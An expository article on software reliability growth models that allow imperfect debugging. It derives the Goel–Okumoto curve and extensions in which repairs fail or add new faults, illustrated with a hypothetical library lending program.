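# Software reliability models in which repairs add new faults

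## What the models count, and the assumption that every repair succeeds

A software reliability model describes mathematically how often a program fails while people test and repair it. Engineers fit the model to the failures so far and use it to estimate how many faults remain, how long the program will run before it fails again, and when testing can stop. *Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002) uses the standard definition of reliability, which is the probability that a program runs without failure for a specified time in a specified environment. Jelinski and Moranda, and independently Shooman, developed the first models in the early 1970s, borrowing ideas from the older study of hardware.

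Software does not wear out like a valve or a bearing, so a fault remains until someone changes the code, and a proper correction is permanent. Most early models therefore assume that a new program contains a fixed number of faults, which testing and repair gradually remove. In practice, a repair can fail to fix its target or add a new fault. A family of later models, usually called imperfect debugging models, allows for both. These models change only a term or two of the earlier equations, so the earlier equations come first.

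### Faults, failures and repairs

Suppose a public library has a new lending program of about 10,000 lines, and one line always treats February as 28 days long. That line is a *fault*, a defect in a program that can cause wrong behaviour. It does no harm until 20 February 2028, when a reader borrows a book for three weeks and the slip gives the return date as 13 March, one day too late. The wrong slip is a *failure*, an observed instance of wrong behaviour. The fault exists from the moment the programmer types the line, but, as van Pul points out in *A General Introduction to Software Reliability*, a failure comes to light only when somebody runs the program. A *repair* is a change a programmer makes to remove the fault behind a failure.

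One fault can cause any number of failures. For example, every three-week loan that day gets a wrong slip. In the simplest models, the programmer fixes the faulty line after the first failure, so the number of failures equals the number of repairs.

The *fault content*, a(t), is the number of faults present at the start, written a, plus all those added by time t. For the library program, let a be 100. This figure is hypothetical but plausible. *Effect of Manpower Deployment and Bug Generation on Software Error Models* (Shooman and Natarajan, 1977) describes an experiment at Bell Laboratories in which programmers debugged a 4,000-line machine-language program and found 45 real errors, or about one per hundred lines. If no repair adds a fault, a(t) stays at 100.

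Time in these models means time spent testing. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, prefer to measure it as processor time, because a program can't fail when it isn't running, but weeks of testing at a steady pace are good enough for the library. The *detection rate*, b, is the rate at which each remaining fault is found per unit of testing time. With b = 0.05 per week, each remaining fault has about a one-in-twenty chance of being found in a given week, and takes 20 weeks to find on average. The simplest models give every fault the same b, although real faults differ a good deal (the February line can go unnoticed for years).

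Two more quantities describe the program as a whole. The *mean value function*, m(t), is the expected number of failures by time t. The *failure intensity*, λ(t), is the slope of m(t), or the expected number of failures per unit of time at time t.

### A random count with a changing average

Testers cannot predict when the next failure will occur, because they don't know where the faults are or which inputs will come next. The models therefore treat the number of failures as random and describe its average. They usually use a Poisson process, which Musa and Ackerman compare to calls arriving at a switchboard or taxis breaking down in a city. In a Poisson process, events happen one at a time, and the number in one period does not affect the number in any separate period. The process is homogeneous if the average rate stays the same. If the rate changes over time, as when a switchboard gets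 200 calls an hour in the morning and 20 an hour at night, it is a *nonhomogeneous Poisson process* (NHPP). The average failure rate of a program under repair also changes, falling over time.

In symbols, let N(t) be the number of failures by time t, with N(0) = 0. In a very short interval Δt after time t, the chance of one failure is about λ(t)Δt and the chance of two or more is negligible. It follows that N(t) has a Poisson distribution with mean m(t):

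P{N(t) = n} = m(t)^n · e^(−m(t)) / n!, for n = 0, 1, 2, …

For the failures between two times s and t, the mean is m(t) − m(s). Setting n = 0 then gives the probability that the program gets from s to t without failing:

e^(−[m(t) − m(s)])

This is the reliability defined at the start. The curve m(t) determines everything about the process, so building an NHPP model means choosing that curve.

### The Goel–Okumoto model

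In 1979 Goel and Okumoto published the choice that most later work starts from. They took testers to find faults at a rate proportional to the number still there. After m failures and m successful repairs, a − m faults remain, and testers find each at rate b, so

dm/dt = b(a − m), with m(0) = 0.

To solve this, write u for the faults that remain, u = a − m. Then du/dt = −bu, and u starts at a, which gives u = a·e^(−bt). Hence

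m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)) and λ(t) = ab·e^(−bt).

Shooman had already proposed that programmers correct errors at a rate proportional to the number remaining, and Shooman and Natarajan derive the same exponential curve from that assumption. Goel and Okumoto added a Poisson process with this curve as its mean, which made it possible to attach probabilities to forecasts.

For the library program, with a = 100 and b = 0.05 per week, the expected failure rate starts at 5 a week. After 52 weeks of testing, the expected total is 100 × (1 − e^(−2.6)), or 92.6 failures.

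| Weeks of testing | Failures expected so far | Faults expected to remain | Failure intensity (per week) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 5.00 |
| 13 | 47.8 | 52.2 | 2.61 |
| 26 | 72.7 | 27.3 | 1.36 |
| 52 | 92.6 | 7.4 | 0.37 |
| 104 | 99.4 | 0.6 | 0.03 |

The expected number of remaining faults halves about every 14 weeks, and the expected total number of failures never exceeds 100, however long testing continues. If the library opens the program to readers after 52 weeks and they use it at the same pace as the testers, they should encounter an average of 1.35 failures in the next four weeks. The chance that they encounter none is e^(−1.35), or about 26 per cent.

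The number 100 is itself an average, because the Goel–Okumoto model treats the starting number of faults as a Poisson variable with mean 100. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, so the count at week 52 has a mean of 92.6 and a standard deviation of 9.6, and it can exceed 100. In the older Jelinski–Moranda model, the program starts with exactly 100 faults and the failure intensity drops by the same amount at each repair. The average count is the same, but the standard deviation is only 2.6 because the starting number is fixed.

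This also explains why the model can treat the failure counts in separate periods as independent. Suppose the testers expect 18 failures in the first four weeks and get 30. Fewer faults are left, but a program that yields 30 failures so quickly probably held more than 100 faults to begin with. In the Goel–Okumoto model the two effects cancel exactly, so the forecast for week five does not change. This is why van Pul can describe the model's failure rate as a fixed function of time that does not depend on the debugging. Lyu regards the two models as indistinguishable for practical purposes.

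Lyu also offers an explanation for why such a crude curve fits as often as it does. If each fault has its own detection rate and the resulting m(t) is expanded around the average rate, the first term is the exponential. The Goel–Okumoto curve is therefore a first approximation to any curve that a finite number of initial faults can produce. This is a good defence of giving all faults the same b, but not of the fixed stock, because the argument already assumes a finite number of initial faults with none added.

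The models calculate the number of remaining faults as a − m, where a is the fixed initial number of faults and m is the number of failures seen so far. This is right only if every failure leads at once to a successful repair and no repair adds a fault. The assumption that repairs are immediate matters least, because testers can leave repeat failures out of the count while a fault awaits repair, as both van Pul and Musa and Ackerman suggest. No such simple correction works for repairs that add faults, because a failure caused by a new fault looks just like one caused by an old fault.

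### Finite and infinite totals

Musa and Okumoto (1983), in *Software Reliability Models*, classified models partly by what happens to m(t) as testing continues forever. A model is *finite-failure* if m(t) approaches a ceiling and *infinite-failure* if m(t) grows without bound. The Goel–Okumoto model is finite-failure, with ceiling a.

Musa and Okumoto's own logarithmic model is the best-known infinite one. In it the failure intensity still falls with each repair, but by less and less:

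m(t) = (1/θ)·ln(λ₀θt + 1)

where λ₀ is the starting intensity and θ sets how fast the intensity falls. With λ₀ = 5 per week and θ = 0.02, this gives 91 failures in the first year, very close to the 92.6 above. After ten years it gives 199, against 100. A year of data would hardly separate the two, and real records often do not separate the categories either. Li, Dohi and Okamura (2023), in *Are Infinite-Failure NHPP-Based Software Reliability Models Useful?*, fitted eleven models of each kind to sixteen sets of failure data. On the Akaike information criterion, a score for fit that penalises extra parameters, the best finite model won on eight sets and the best infinite model on the other eight.

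A model's total can be infinite even if repairs never add faults, because the program may have an unlimited supply of ever rarer faults, all repaired perfectly. When repairs do add faults, telling which category a model belongs to from its equations requires a separate test.

### Early doubts about perfect repair

Shooman had helped introduce the assumption that a program has a fixed total number of faults, but by January 1977, two years before Goel and Okumoto's paper, he was arguing against it. In a report written at the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force's Rome Air Development Center, he and Natarajan said that earlier models had used a fixed total because it kept the mathematics simpler. They dropped the assumption because it was "contrary to practical experience". Program managers had told them that every debugging process generates a certain number of bugs.

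They list five ways in which this happens. The examples from the library program are hypothetical.

1. The correction works only locally. The programmer mends the due-date routine, while a second copy of the calendar rule, in the reservations routine, goes on giving February 28 days.
2. A typing slip spoils the correction. The programmer types 19 where 29 should stand.
3. The correction rests on a wrong diagnosis. The programmer blames the printing of the slip and changes that, and the calendar line stays as it was.
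4. The correction succeeds and creates another error. Due dates come out right, but the new code stops dead on any loan that runs past 31 December.
5. Somebody detects an error and nobody corrects it. Shooman and Natarajan include this case because such errors behave in many ways like generated ones.

The items do two kinds of damage. In the third and fifth, and largely in the first, the old fault remains, so the program still has its 100 faults and the testers have lost some time. In the fourth, a new fault replaces the old one, so the total that testers must eventually find goes up. A typing slip can do either. As long as some attempts succeed, failed repairs alone only delay the removal of all the faults, but repairs that add faults can prevent it. In their abstract, Shooman and Natarajan distinguish invalid corrections from new bugs that arise out of correcting something else, but they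 put both into a single rate of error generation. They then discuss debugging that never stabilizes and the point at which rewriting a program is cheaper.

Their list rests on weak evidence. The managers offered only testimony, and the Bell Laboratories experiment, as the paper notes, did not examine how many errors the repairs generated. The paper also plots corrections over time for seven large programs, using data from Shooman's earlier work. The cumulative curves resembled the exponential only in the later part of debugging, which the paper attributes to staffing. If the number of people on a project rises and then falls while each person's yield decays exponentially, the product of the two has roughly the observed shape. This explanation could not be checked quantitatively, and the misfit, though it might suggest imperfect repair, does not show whether repairs added faults.

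Later writers have criticized the assumption but mostly kept using it. Van Pul calls perfect repair not very realistic. Gokhale, Lyu and Trivedi (2004), in *Analysis of Software Fault Removal Policies*, call instant and perfect removal impractical, and cite Levendel (1990) for the claim that most of the faults customers meet are ones that programmers reintroduced while removing others. That would be a startling proportion if it held generally, and one reference is weak support for it. The three also explain that the assumption lasts because, without it, the usual models no longer yield a neat formula for the quantities engineers want.

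Another way to deal with this is to keep the curve and change what a means. Musa and Ackerman's basic model has the same exponential form as Goel and Okumoto's, but they allow its corrections to be "possibly imperfect" and define the ceiling as the total number of failures testers would ever see. The library's 100 is then a count of failures, and the program may have started with fewer than 100 faults, with bad fixes accounting for the rest.

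## Writing the model when each repair may add faults

Shooman and Natarajan put failed corrections and newly created bugs into a single rate, which later modellers split in two. Li and Pham (2017), in *A testing-coverage software reliability model considering fault removal efficiency and error generation*, call a failed correction "imperfect fault removal" and the creation of a new bug "error generation". Only error generation raises the fault content, which includes the faults that programmers have already removed.

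Two numbers describe how good the repairs are. The *removal probability*, p, is the chance that a repair removes its target fault. The *introduction rate*, β, is the average number of faults each repair adds. The Goel–Okumoto model is the case where p = 1 and β = 0.

### Repairs that miss their target

The first models to drop perfect repair mostly changed p alone. In 1979, the year of their better-known model, Goel and Okumoto also published one in which the number of remaining faults falls by one with probability p after each failure, and otherwise stays the same. Kapur and Garg used the same idea in a Poisson process in 1990. Subburaj, Gopal and Kapur (2007), in *A Software Reliability Growth Model for Vital Quality Metrics*, summarize the reasoning behind it: programmers don't always know a program well enough to find the cause of a failure, so one fault can cause several failures before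 anyone removes it.

After m failures, programmers have removed pm faults on average, and a − pm remain. Therefore

dm/dt = b(a − pm), which gives m(t) = (a/p)(1 − e^(−pbt)).

With p = 0.5, each fault in the library program causes two failures on average, so the testers eventually see about 200 failures from 100 faults. With p = 0.05, they see about 2,000. The total is finite for any p above zero, so a model with p alone can't describe a program that gets worse under repair. Kremer's 1983 model, which Li and Pham mention, is an exception among the early models. It is a birth–death process, a random count that can rise as well as fall, and it allows for both kinds of bad repair.

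### Deriving the model with new faults

Ohba and Chou (1989), in *Does Imperfect Debugging Affect Software Reliability Growth?*, extended the Goel–Okumoto model to allow for new faults. According to Subburaj and colleagues, Ohba and Chou added one parameter, β, the probability of introducing a new error when fixing a detected one (0 ≤ β < 1).

The derivation follows the same route as before. Programmers repair each failure at once, so the expected number of repairs by time t is m(t). Each repair adds β faults on average, so the fault content is

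a(t) = a + βm(t).

Every repair also removes its target, because p is still 1. The number of faults remaining, x, is the fault content minus the faults removed:

x = a + βm − m = a − (1 − β)m.

Each repair therefore lowers the stock by 1 − β on average, where a perfect repair lowers it by 1. Testers find each remaining fault at rate b, so

dm/dt = bx = b[a − (1 − β)m], with m(0) = 0.

To solve this, note that x changes at −(1 − β) times the rate at which m changes. Hence dx/dt = −(1 − β)bx, and since x starts at a,

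x(t) = a·e^(−(1−β)bt).

Putting this back into x = a − (1 − β)m gives

m(t) = [a/(1 − β)]·(1 − e^(−(1−β)bt)).

The formula reduces to the Goel–Okumoto curve when β = 0. Samal, Kushwaha and Kumar (2023), in *A Testing-Effort Based SRGM Incorporating Imperfect Debugging and Change Point*, derive the same formula from a pair of equations, dm/dt = b[a(t) − m] and da/dt = β·dm/dt, and credit it to Hoang Pham. Subburaj and colleagues write that Ohba and Chou and, separately, Kapur and Garg developed similar models.

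As testing continues, m(t) approaches a/(1 − β). For example, with a = 100 and β = 0.5, repairing the original 100 faults adds 50 new ones, repairing those adds 25, and so on. The total is 100 + 50 + 25 + … = 100/(1 − 0.5) = 200. The formula covers new faults as well as original ones because testers can't tell them apart, and programmers are as likely to add a fault when repairing either kind.

At β = 1 the formula divides by zero, so this case needs the original equation. The term in m disappears and dm/dt = ab, which gives

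m(t) = abt.

Every repair replaces one fault with another. The program always has a faults, and failures arrive at the same rate for ever.

When β is above 1, both 1 − β and the exponent change sign, and the solution reads more naturally as

m(t) = [a/(β − 1)]·(e^((β−1)bt) − 1).

If each repair adds more than one new fault on average, the number of faults grows exponentially, and so does the failure rate. Ohba and Chou's definition excludes this case because it uses the probability that a repair adds a fault, which can't exceed 1. But one repair can add several faults. For example, a change to a shared routine might break three programs that call it.

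### The library program with bad repairs

The table keeps a = 100 faults and b = 0.05 per week and varies only β.

| β | Failures expected by week 52 | Faults added by week 52 | Faults remaining at week 52 | Failures expected in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6 | 0 | 7.4 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 145.5 | 72.7 | 27.3 | 200 |
| 0.95 | 243.8 | 231.6 | 87.8 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 260.0 | 260.0 | 100 | unbounded |
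| 1.1 | 296.9 | 326.6 | 129.7 | unbounded |

At β = 0.95, the programmers make about 244 repairs in a year, and the program ends up with about 12 fewer faults than at the start. The total number of repairs is finite, but the stock of faults falls slowly because its rate of decline is proportional to 1 − β. Reducing the stock to 7.4 faults takes 1,040 weeks, or 20 years, compared with 52 weeks under perfect repair. At β = 1.1, the stock doubles every 139 weeks.

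Bad repairs also lower the reliability the library can promise its readers. The expected number of failures between t and t + x is m(x)·e^(−(1−β)bt), and the chance of no failures in that period is e raised to minus that number. With perfect repair, the chance of four weeks without a failure after a year of testing was about 26 per cent. With β = 0.5, the expected number of failures in those four weeks is 5.2, and the chance of none is about 0.6 per cent.

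These forecasts look steadier than they should because the equation a(t) = a + βm(t) ties new faults to the *expected* number of failures, not the number that actually occur. This keeps the process Poisson, with independent counts in separate periods, but it doesn't match the repair process the model is meant to describe. Suppose β = 1, so each repair replaces the fault it removes with exactly one new fault. The number of faults then never changes, so a program that started with 110 faults averages 5.5 failures a week, and one that started with 90 averages 4.5. The two effects that cancel in the Goel–Okumoto model don't cancel here, so a bad first month suggests that later months will also have more failures than expected.

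The effect on the spread is large. If the starting number of faults is Poisson with mean 100, its variance is also 100. By week 52 each starting fault has produced 2.6 failures on average, so this adds 2.6² × 100 = 676 to the variance of the failure count, on top of the 260 from the timing of failures. The standard deviation is about 31, compared with 16 in the Poisson model. Forecast error bars from Poisson models are likely to be too narrow when β is high.

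### Ohba and Chou's answer to their own question

According to Subburaj and colleagues, Ohba and Chou concluded that conventional models give fairly accurate estimates even when repair is imperfect. They reasoned that the new faults might be negligibly few, and that the error in estimating the model's parameters might absorb the effect.

The algebra supports a stronger version of the second reason. Write A for a/(1 − β) and k for (1 − β)b. Then

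m(t) = A(1 − e^(−kt)),

which is the Goel–Okumoto curve with different constants. If β is really 0.5 in the library program, an engineer who assumes perfect repair will fit A = 200 and k = 0.025 and forecast the expected number of failures correctly for as long as β and b hold steady.

The engineer misreads the fitted 200 as the number of faults at the start, which was actually 100. At week 52 the engineer subtracts 145.5 failures from 200 and concludes that 54.5 faults remain, but the program contains only 27.3. Future repairs will create the other 27.2. This may do no harm when choosing a release date, because 54.5 failures do lie ahead. It does matter to a manager deciding whether to keep repairing, because the fitted model describes a large backlog being cleared by repairs that add no faults, while the real repairs create half of the faults that need fixing.

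The Kapur–Garg curve with p = 0.5 also has the same constants, so failure counts alone are not enough to determine β. A team that fails to remove the fault in half its repairs and a team that adds a fault with every second repair would have the same expected number of failures at every point in time.

Kapur, Pham and colleagues (2011) take a less relaxed view. In their operations research textbook, *Software Reliability Assessment with OR Applications*, they write that allowing for how well teams test and debug "can give absolutely different results" from assuming perfect repair. Both positions are defensible because they concern different quantities. Predicted future failures are the same for any fixed β below 1, but the estimated number of faults in the program depends on β. Ohba and Chou's reassurance fails once β reaches 1, because a Goel–Okumoto curve always flattens, while the true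 curve is straight or bends upwards.

### Combining both kinds of bad repair

Zhang, Teng and Pham (2003), in *Considering fault removal efficiency in software reliability assessment*, combine p and β in one model, in which a repair can add new faults whether or not it removes the fault it was meant to fix.

After m repairs, programmers have removed pm faults and added βm, so the number remaining is a − (p − β)m. The earlier derivation goes through with p − β in place of 1 − β. If the detection rate b is constant,

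m(t) = [a/(p − β)]·(1 − e^(−(p−β)bt)).

Suppose the library's programmers remove the fault they are repairing nine times in ten and add one new fault in every ten repairs. Then p − β = 0.8, and the expected lifetime total is 125 failures. By week 52, the expected number of failures seen by the testers is 109.4, and the expected number of faults remaining is 12.5.

Including p moves the break-even point to β = p, which can be well below one new fault per repair. If programmers remove the target fault in three of every five repairs and add three new faults over the same five, the number of faults doesn't fall, even though β is only 0.6. The number of *faults added per fault removed*, R, equals β/p in this model. The total number of faults falls when R is below 1 and grows when R is above 1.

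The formula that Zhang and colleagues published is more elaborate because they let the detection rate rise as people learn the system. Li and Pham reproduce it. With two letters changed to avoid a clash (k here is their α, and r is their b), it is

m(t) = [a/(p − β)]·{1 − [(1 + k)e^(−rt) / (1 + k·e^(−rt))]^((c/r)(p − β))}.

The parameters have these meanings:

- a is the number of faults at the start.
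- p is the removal probability and β the introduction rate, both constant.
- c is the highest detection rate per fault, which the team approaches as it gains experience.
- r is the speed of learning.
- k fixes how far below c the team begins, since the detection rate at time zero is c/(1 + k).

The detection rate at time t is c/(1 + k·e^(−rt)), and the long bracket comes from integrating that rate from 0 to t. When k = 0 there is no learning, the bracket reduces to e^(−rt), and the formula becomes the one with constant b = c. Suppose the library's testers start at 0.01 per week and work up to 0.05, with k = 4 and r = 0.1. They reach half their final rate after about 14 weeks, and the expected number of failures by week 52 is 95.5, compared with 109.4 at a constant rate of 0.05. Li and Pham's table lists the fault content for this model as βm(t), which omits the starting number of faults,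 a. The formula for m(t) follows only if the fault content is a + βm(t).

Li and Pham's own model replaces the learning curve with a measure of how much code the tests have covered. The factor p − β (p − α in their notation) appears in the same two places. *Software Reliability Growth Model Considering Imperfect Debugging and Fault Removal Efficiency* (Samal, 2025) combines the same two kinds of bad repair.

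Estimates of β from these models are hard to trust. Subburaj and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues required β to be less than p and obtained introduction rates of 0.012 and 0.00054 in two case studies. With p = 1, a rate of 0.012 would raise the library's lifetime total from 100 failures to 101.2. Subburaj and colleagues concluded from this and earlier work that bad repairs add a negligible number of faults. Two projects are weak support for that conclusion, particularly when the estimates come from fitting failure counts and the condition β < p rules out a growing stock of faults in advance.

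Samal, Kushwaha and Kumar avoided the estimation problem by choosing β themselves. For a record of 128 failures over 19 test periods, they set β at 0.2 for roughly the first eleven periods and 0.5 afterwards, and estimated the other parameters. In their fit, the program starts with about 90 faults, so the other 38 or more must be new. That result follows from the β values they chose, so it is not evidence about the repairs.

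Published removal efficiencies also need care when used as values of p, because the term usually means something else. Purnaiah, Rama Krishna and Bala Venkata Kishore (2012), in *Fault Removal Efficiency in Software Reliability Growth Model*, define it as the percentage of bugs that reviews, inspections and tests eliminate. If unit testing finds 30 of the library program's 100 faults and programmers fix all 30 correctly, the removal efficiency is 30 per cent but p is 1. A model that used 0.3 as p would predict more than three failures for every fault. Li and Pham support the idea that p is below 1 with removal efficiencies of 15 to 50 per cent for unit testing, 25 to 40 per cent for integration testing and 25 to 55 per cent for system testing. These ranges mostly reflect how many faults a stage of testing misses, which the detection rate already accounts for.

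### Musa's fault reduction factor

John Musa used a single number for the quality of repairs. His *fault reduction factor*, B, is the net number of faults removed per failure. When every failure leads to one repair, that is

B = p − β,

and the total number of failures is a/B. The factor therefore converts the ceiling of Musa and Ackerman's basic model into a number of faults.

Engineers still use the factor for prediction before they have any failure data. PTC, which sells engineering software, gives a default of 0.955 in the documentation for its *General Software Model* calculator. At that value, a program with 100 faults produces about 105 failures over its lifetime. The default could mean that every repair removes its intended fault and β = 0.045, or that repairs never add faults and p = 0.955. A user doesn't need to know which, because the calculator uses only the difference p − β.

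B can also exceed 1, because programmers investigating one failure sometimes notice and fix other faults that haven't yet caused failures. Subburaj and colleagues call this efficient debugging, and they replace p in the Kapur–Garg model with a "debugging index" that can take any positive value. At an index of 1.25, the library's 100 faults would cause only 80 failures, since programmers would remove the other 20 faults before anyone ran into them. A value of B near 1 is therefore ambiguous, since programmers might be adding no faults, or adding a good many while removing a similar number of extra ones.

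### Counting faults by test session

Test teams often record how many faults they find each day or week, but not the exact times. Hou, Kuo and Chang, in *Hyper-Geometric Distribution Software Reliability Growth Model with Imperfect Debugging*, built a model for such records by extending earlier work by Tohma and others, who treated each session of tests as a draw from an urn. A session exposes w faults, some of which the testers already know about. If the program has 100 faults, the testers have found 48, and a session exposes 5, on average 5 × 52/100 = 2.6 of them are new. The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of each possible number of new faults.

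Hou and colleagues add new faults after each session. If session i reveals N_i new faults and the introduction rate during that session is β_i, the fault content rises by β_i·N_i. They assume that each session exposes a constant share, q, of all the faults the program has contained so far. The expected number remaining then falls by a factor of 1 − (1 − β_i)q in session i. When β is the same throughout, the expected number found after i sessions is

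[a/(1 − β)]·{1 − [1 − (1 − β)q]^i}.

This is the Ohba–Chou formula with a power in place of the exponential, and Hou and colleagues show that the two agree exactly at the end of every session if

q = (1 − e^(−(1−β)b))/(1 − β).

For the library program with β = 0.5 and weekly sessions, q is 0.0494, slightly less than b = 0.05, and the expected count at week 52 is again 145.5. Using b in place of q would give 146.4, so the correction makes little difference when testing is slow.

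They argue that programmers get better at repairing a system as they work on it, so their model replaces the constant β with a β_i that falls along a learning curve from a starting value below 1 towards zero. Since no later β_i exceeds the first, the total number of faults found is at most a/(1 − β_1), which is always finite. The proof is sound, but the result depends on the choice of curve. If programmers got worse at repairs as the code grew more tangled, the model would need a different curve.

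Hou and colleagues fitted the model to two records. The first came from the Tropico-R telephone switching system, in which testers found 460 faults over 81 sessions. The original model, with perfect repair, estimated 545.7 initial faults. The new model estimated 366.5 and reduced the sum of squared errors from 8,181 to 6,568, but it has two more parameters. On the second record, which covered 25 sessions, the two models gave the same fit, with about 136 initial faults, and β was effectively zero.

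For the first record, Hou and colleagues put the number of faults introduced at about 93. That matches 460 − 366.5, the faults found minus the faults at the start, so it leaves out any new faults that testers had not yet found. Their fitted values and equations give about 146 faults added and about 49 remaining after the last session, compared with about 77 remaining under the perfect-repair fit. The choice of model changes the estimated starting number of faults by a third, a good deal more than Ohba and Chou's reassurance suggests.

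But the fitted learning curve is hard to believe. It implies that 98 per cent of repairs in the first session added a fault, and that more than half did so until the fifteenth. The model assumes that testers expose the same share of faults in every session. If the Tropico-R testers were slow at first because they were still learning the system, the number of faults found per session would hold steady for a while before it fell. Because the model fixes the testers' share, it can reproduce that pattern only by adding faults about as fast as programmers remove them. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, c, r and k would account for the same pattern without any added faults.

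## Writing the model when fault content grows with time

In the models so far, a program gains new faults only when someone repairs it. Other modellers choose a curve for the fault content, a(t), in advance and let it run on the clock, whatever repairs programmers make. Testers still find each remaining fault at some rate b(t), which may now change over time, and programmers still remove each fault as soon as it causes a failure. Hence

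dm/dt = b(t)[a(t) − m(t)], with m(0) = 0.

If a(t) and b(t) are both constant, this is the Goel–Okumoto model.

Fixing a(t) in advance makes the equation easy to solve, because m no longer affects a. When the detection rate is a constant b, multiplying both sides by e^(bt) turns the left side into a single slope:

d/dt [m·e^(bt)] = b·a(t)·e^(bt).

The modeller then picks a(t), integrates the right side from 0 to t, and divides by e^(bt).

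The choice also avoids a problem with the repair-driven models, which understate the spread of the failure count because a program with more failures also gets more new faults. Here, new faults do not depend on past failures. If the starting number of faults is a Poisson variable and new faults appear at random at the rate implied by a(t), the failure counts in separate periods are independent.

### Exponential and linear growth

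Yamada, Tokuno and Osaki published the two basic versions in 1992. In both, α is the *growth rate* of fault content over time.

In the exponential version, the fault content grows by a fixed proportion per week, so a(t) = a·e^(αt). The equation becomes

d/dt [m·e^(bt)] = ab·e^((α+b)t).

The integral of the right side from 0 to t is [ab/(α + b)]·(e^((α+b)t) − 1). Dividing by e^(bt) gives

m(t) = [ab/(α + b)]·(e^(αt) − e^(−bt)).

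In the linear version, the program gains the same number of faults every week, so a(t) = a(1 + αt). The right side is now ab(1 + αt)e^(bt). Its integral is a(e^(bt) − 1) from the constant part, plus aαt·e^(bt) − (aα/b)(e^(bt) − 1) from the growing part. Collecting terms and dividing by e^(bt) gives

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))(1 − α/b) + αat.

Both formulas reduce to the Goel–Okumoto curve when α = 0. For the library program, let α be 0.005 per week, with a = 100 and b = 0.05 as before. Both formulas then start by adding half a fault a week. The linear formula keeps adding faults at that rate, while the exponential formula increases the fault content by about 30 per cent a year.

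With these figures the linear formula is 90(1 − e^(−0.05t)) + 0.5t, which looks like a program with 90 original faults plus a constant half a failure a week from another source. Yamada's retrospective, *Software Reliability Modeling Research and Its Brief History in My Career*, describes a model of this form. It splits failures into those caused by faults present before testing and those caused by faults that imperfect debugging introduced later. The first kind tapers off along one of the usual curves, while the second arrives at a constant rate because Yamada assumes it "occurs randomly throughout the operation".

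The two models give the same curve, but the linear model starts with 100 faults and Yamada's split model with 90, so a failure record can't be used to distinguish the two programs. The starting counts differ by ten because new faults in the linear model go undetected for 20 weeks on average, and at half a fault a week this builds up a backlog of ten. The split model has no backlog because failures from new faults occur at their full rate from the first day.

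The names cause some confusion. *Selecting Best Software Reliability Growth Models* (AL-Saati, 2020) lists the 1992 models as "Yamada Imperfect Debugging Model 1" (exponential) and "2" (linear). Its list of imperfect debugging models also includes the "Yamada Exponential Model", m(t) = a(1 − e^(−αr(1 − e^(−βt)))), which assumes that no new faults are added and that the detection rate falls as testing effort runs out.

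### Testers who get better at finding faults

A constant b means that testers are as good on the first day as they will ever be. Pham, Nordmann and Zhang (1999), in *A general imperfect-software-debugging model with S-shaped fault-detection rate*, kept Yamada's linear growth and let the detection rate rise:

b(t) = b/(1 + ψe^(−bt)).

Zhang, Teng and Pham's later model also uses this learning curve, with ψ (psi) in place of k. Most papers call this parameter β. With ψ = 4, the library's testers again start at 0.01 per week and approach 0.05, but they now take about 28 weeks instead of 14 to reach half of their final rate.

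The solution takes one extra step. Multiply both sides of the equation by e^(bt) + ψ instead of e^(bt). Because (e^(bt) + ψ)·b(t) is exactly b·e^(bt), the right side comes out the same as it did for a constant rate:

d/dt [m·(e^(bt) + ψ)] = b·a(t)·e^(bt).

So the answer is the constant-rate answer divided by 1 + ψe^(−bt), whatever a(t) is. For linear growth,

m(t) = [a(1 − e^(−bt))(1 − α/b) + αat] / (1 + ψe^(−bt)).

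The divisor shrinks to 1 as testing continues, so learning delays failures but does not change the long-run curve. The delay can be large in the first year.

| Weeks | Failures expected, constant detection rate | Failures expected, ψ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–13 | 49.5 | 16.0 |
| 14–26 | 29.0 | 21.5 |
| 27–39 | 18.2 | 24.1 |
| 40–52 | 12.6 | 22.7 |
| Whole year | 109.3 | 84.3 |

The cumulative count in the right-hand column follows a stretched S shape. It rises slowly at first, fastest in the third quarter, and then more slowly. By the end of the year, the program has had 126 faults in total in both cases, including those already removed. The learning testers still have about 42 to find, compared with 17 when the detection rate is constant.

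One limitation is that the parameter b sets both the highest detection rate and the speed of learning, so in this model a team that ends up finding faults quickly must also have learned quickly. The later model has separate parameters for the two.

Whether testers learn at all is in dispute. Pham and colleagues, who invented the model, say that learning usually shows up as a changing detection rate, and that published growth curves range from a straight line to the logistic curve. They also cite work suggesting that very little learning might occur in industry, where resources are tight and tests do not reflect actual use of the program. Testing efficiency can still change in that case, because the team switches strategy or because of the order in which the tests reach different parts of the code.

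Huang, Kuo and Lyu (2007), in *An Assessment of Testing-Effort Dependent Software Reliability Growth Models*, write that testers' skills are usually thought to improve and then level off as the remaining faults get harder to find, but that this may not hold within a single development cycle. Another explanation they give for a slow start is the amount of testing done, which they modelled with a logistic curve for processor hours. In one of their datasets, testers removed 328 faults from a database program of about 1.3 million lines in 19 weeks, and for roughly the first three-quarters of that time a trend test showed no clear improvement in the failure rate. A model with the logistic curve and no new faults had a smaller error than the others they compared it with, including Goel and Okumoto's. A flat early stretch may therefore reflect how much testing a team did, and checking this requires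 a record of testing hours.

### Fault content that levels off

Pham and Zhang's 1997 model keeps the rising detection rate and changes the growth law. New faults arrive quickly at first and then tail off:

a(t) = c + a(1 − e^(−αt)).

The letters change meaning here. The starting stock is now c, and a is the total number of faults that will ever be added, so the fault content levels off at c + a. With a constant detection rate, the right side of the equation is b[(c + a)e^(bt) − a·e^((b−α)t)], which integrates term by term. Dividing by e^(bt), and then by 1 + ψe^(−bt) to allow for learning, gives

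m(t) = [1/(1 + ψe^(−bt))]·{(c + a)(1 − e^(−bt)) − [ab/(b − α)]·(e^(−αt) − e^(−bt))}.

*Parameter Estimation and Prediction for NHPP Software Reliability Model* (Song and Chang, 2014) prints this formula without the b in ab/(b − α). With the library's figures, that version gives minus 1,363 failures at week 52, so it is worth checking for the b when copying the formula.

According to Song and Chang, Pham and Zhang attribute the shape to experience. More errors get into the software early on, and by the end "testers possess more knowledge and therefore introduce fewer errors". *An S-shaped software reliability model with imperfect debugging* (Roy, Mahapatra and Dey, 2013) gives much the same reason for a fault content that rises fast early in testing and slowly later. This is reasonable for a team as a whole, but programmers introduce the faults that testers find, so testers' growing skill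 explains a rising b(t) better than a flattening a(t). The argument holds only if programmers learn too, or have less left to change.

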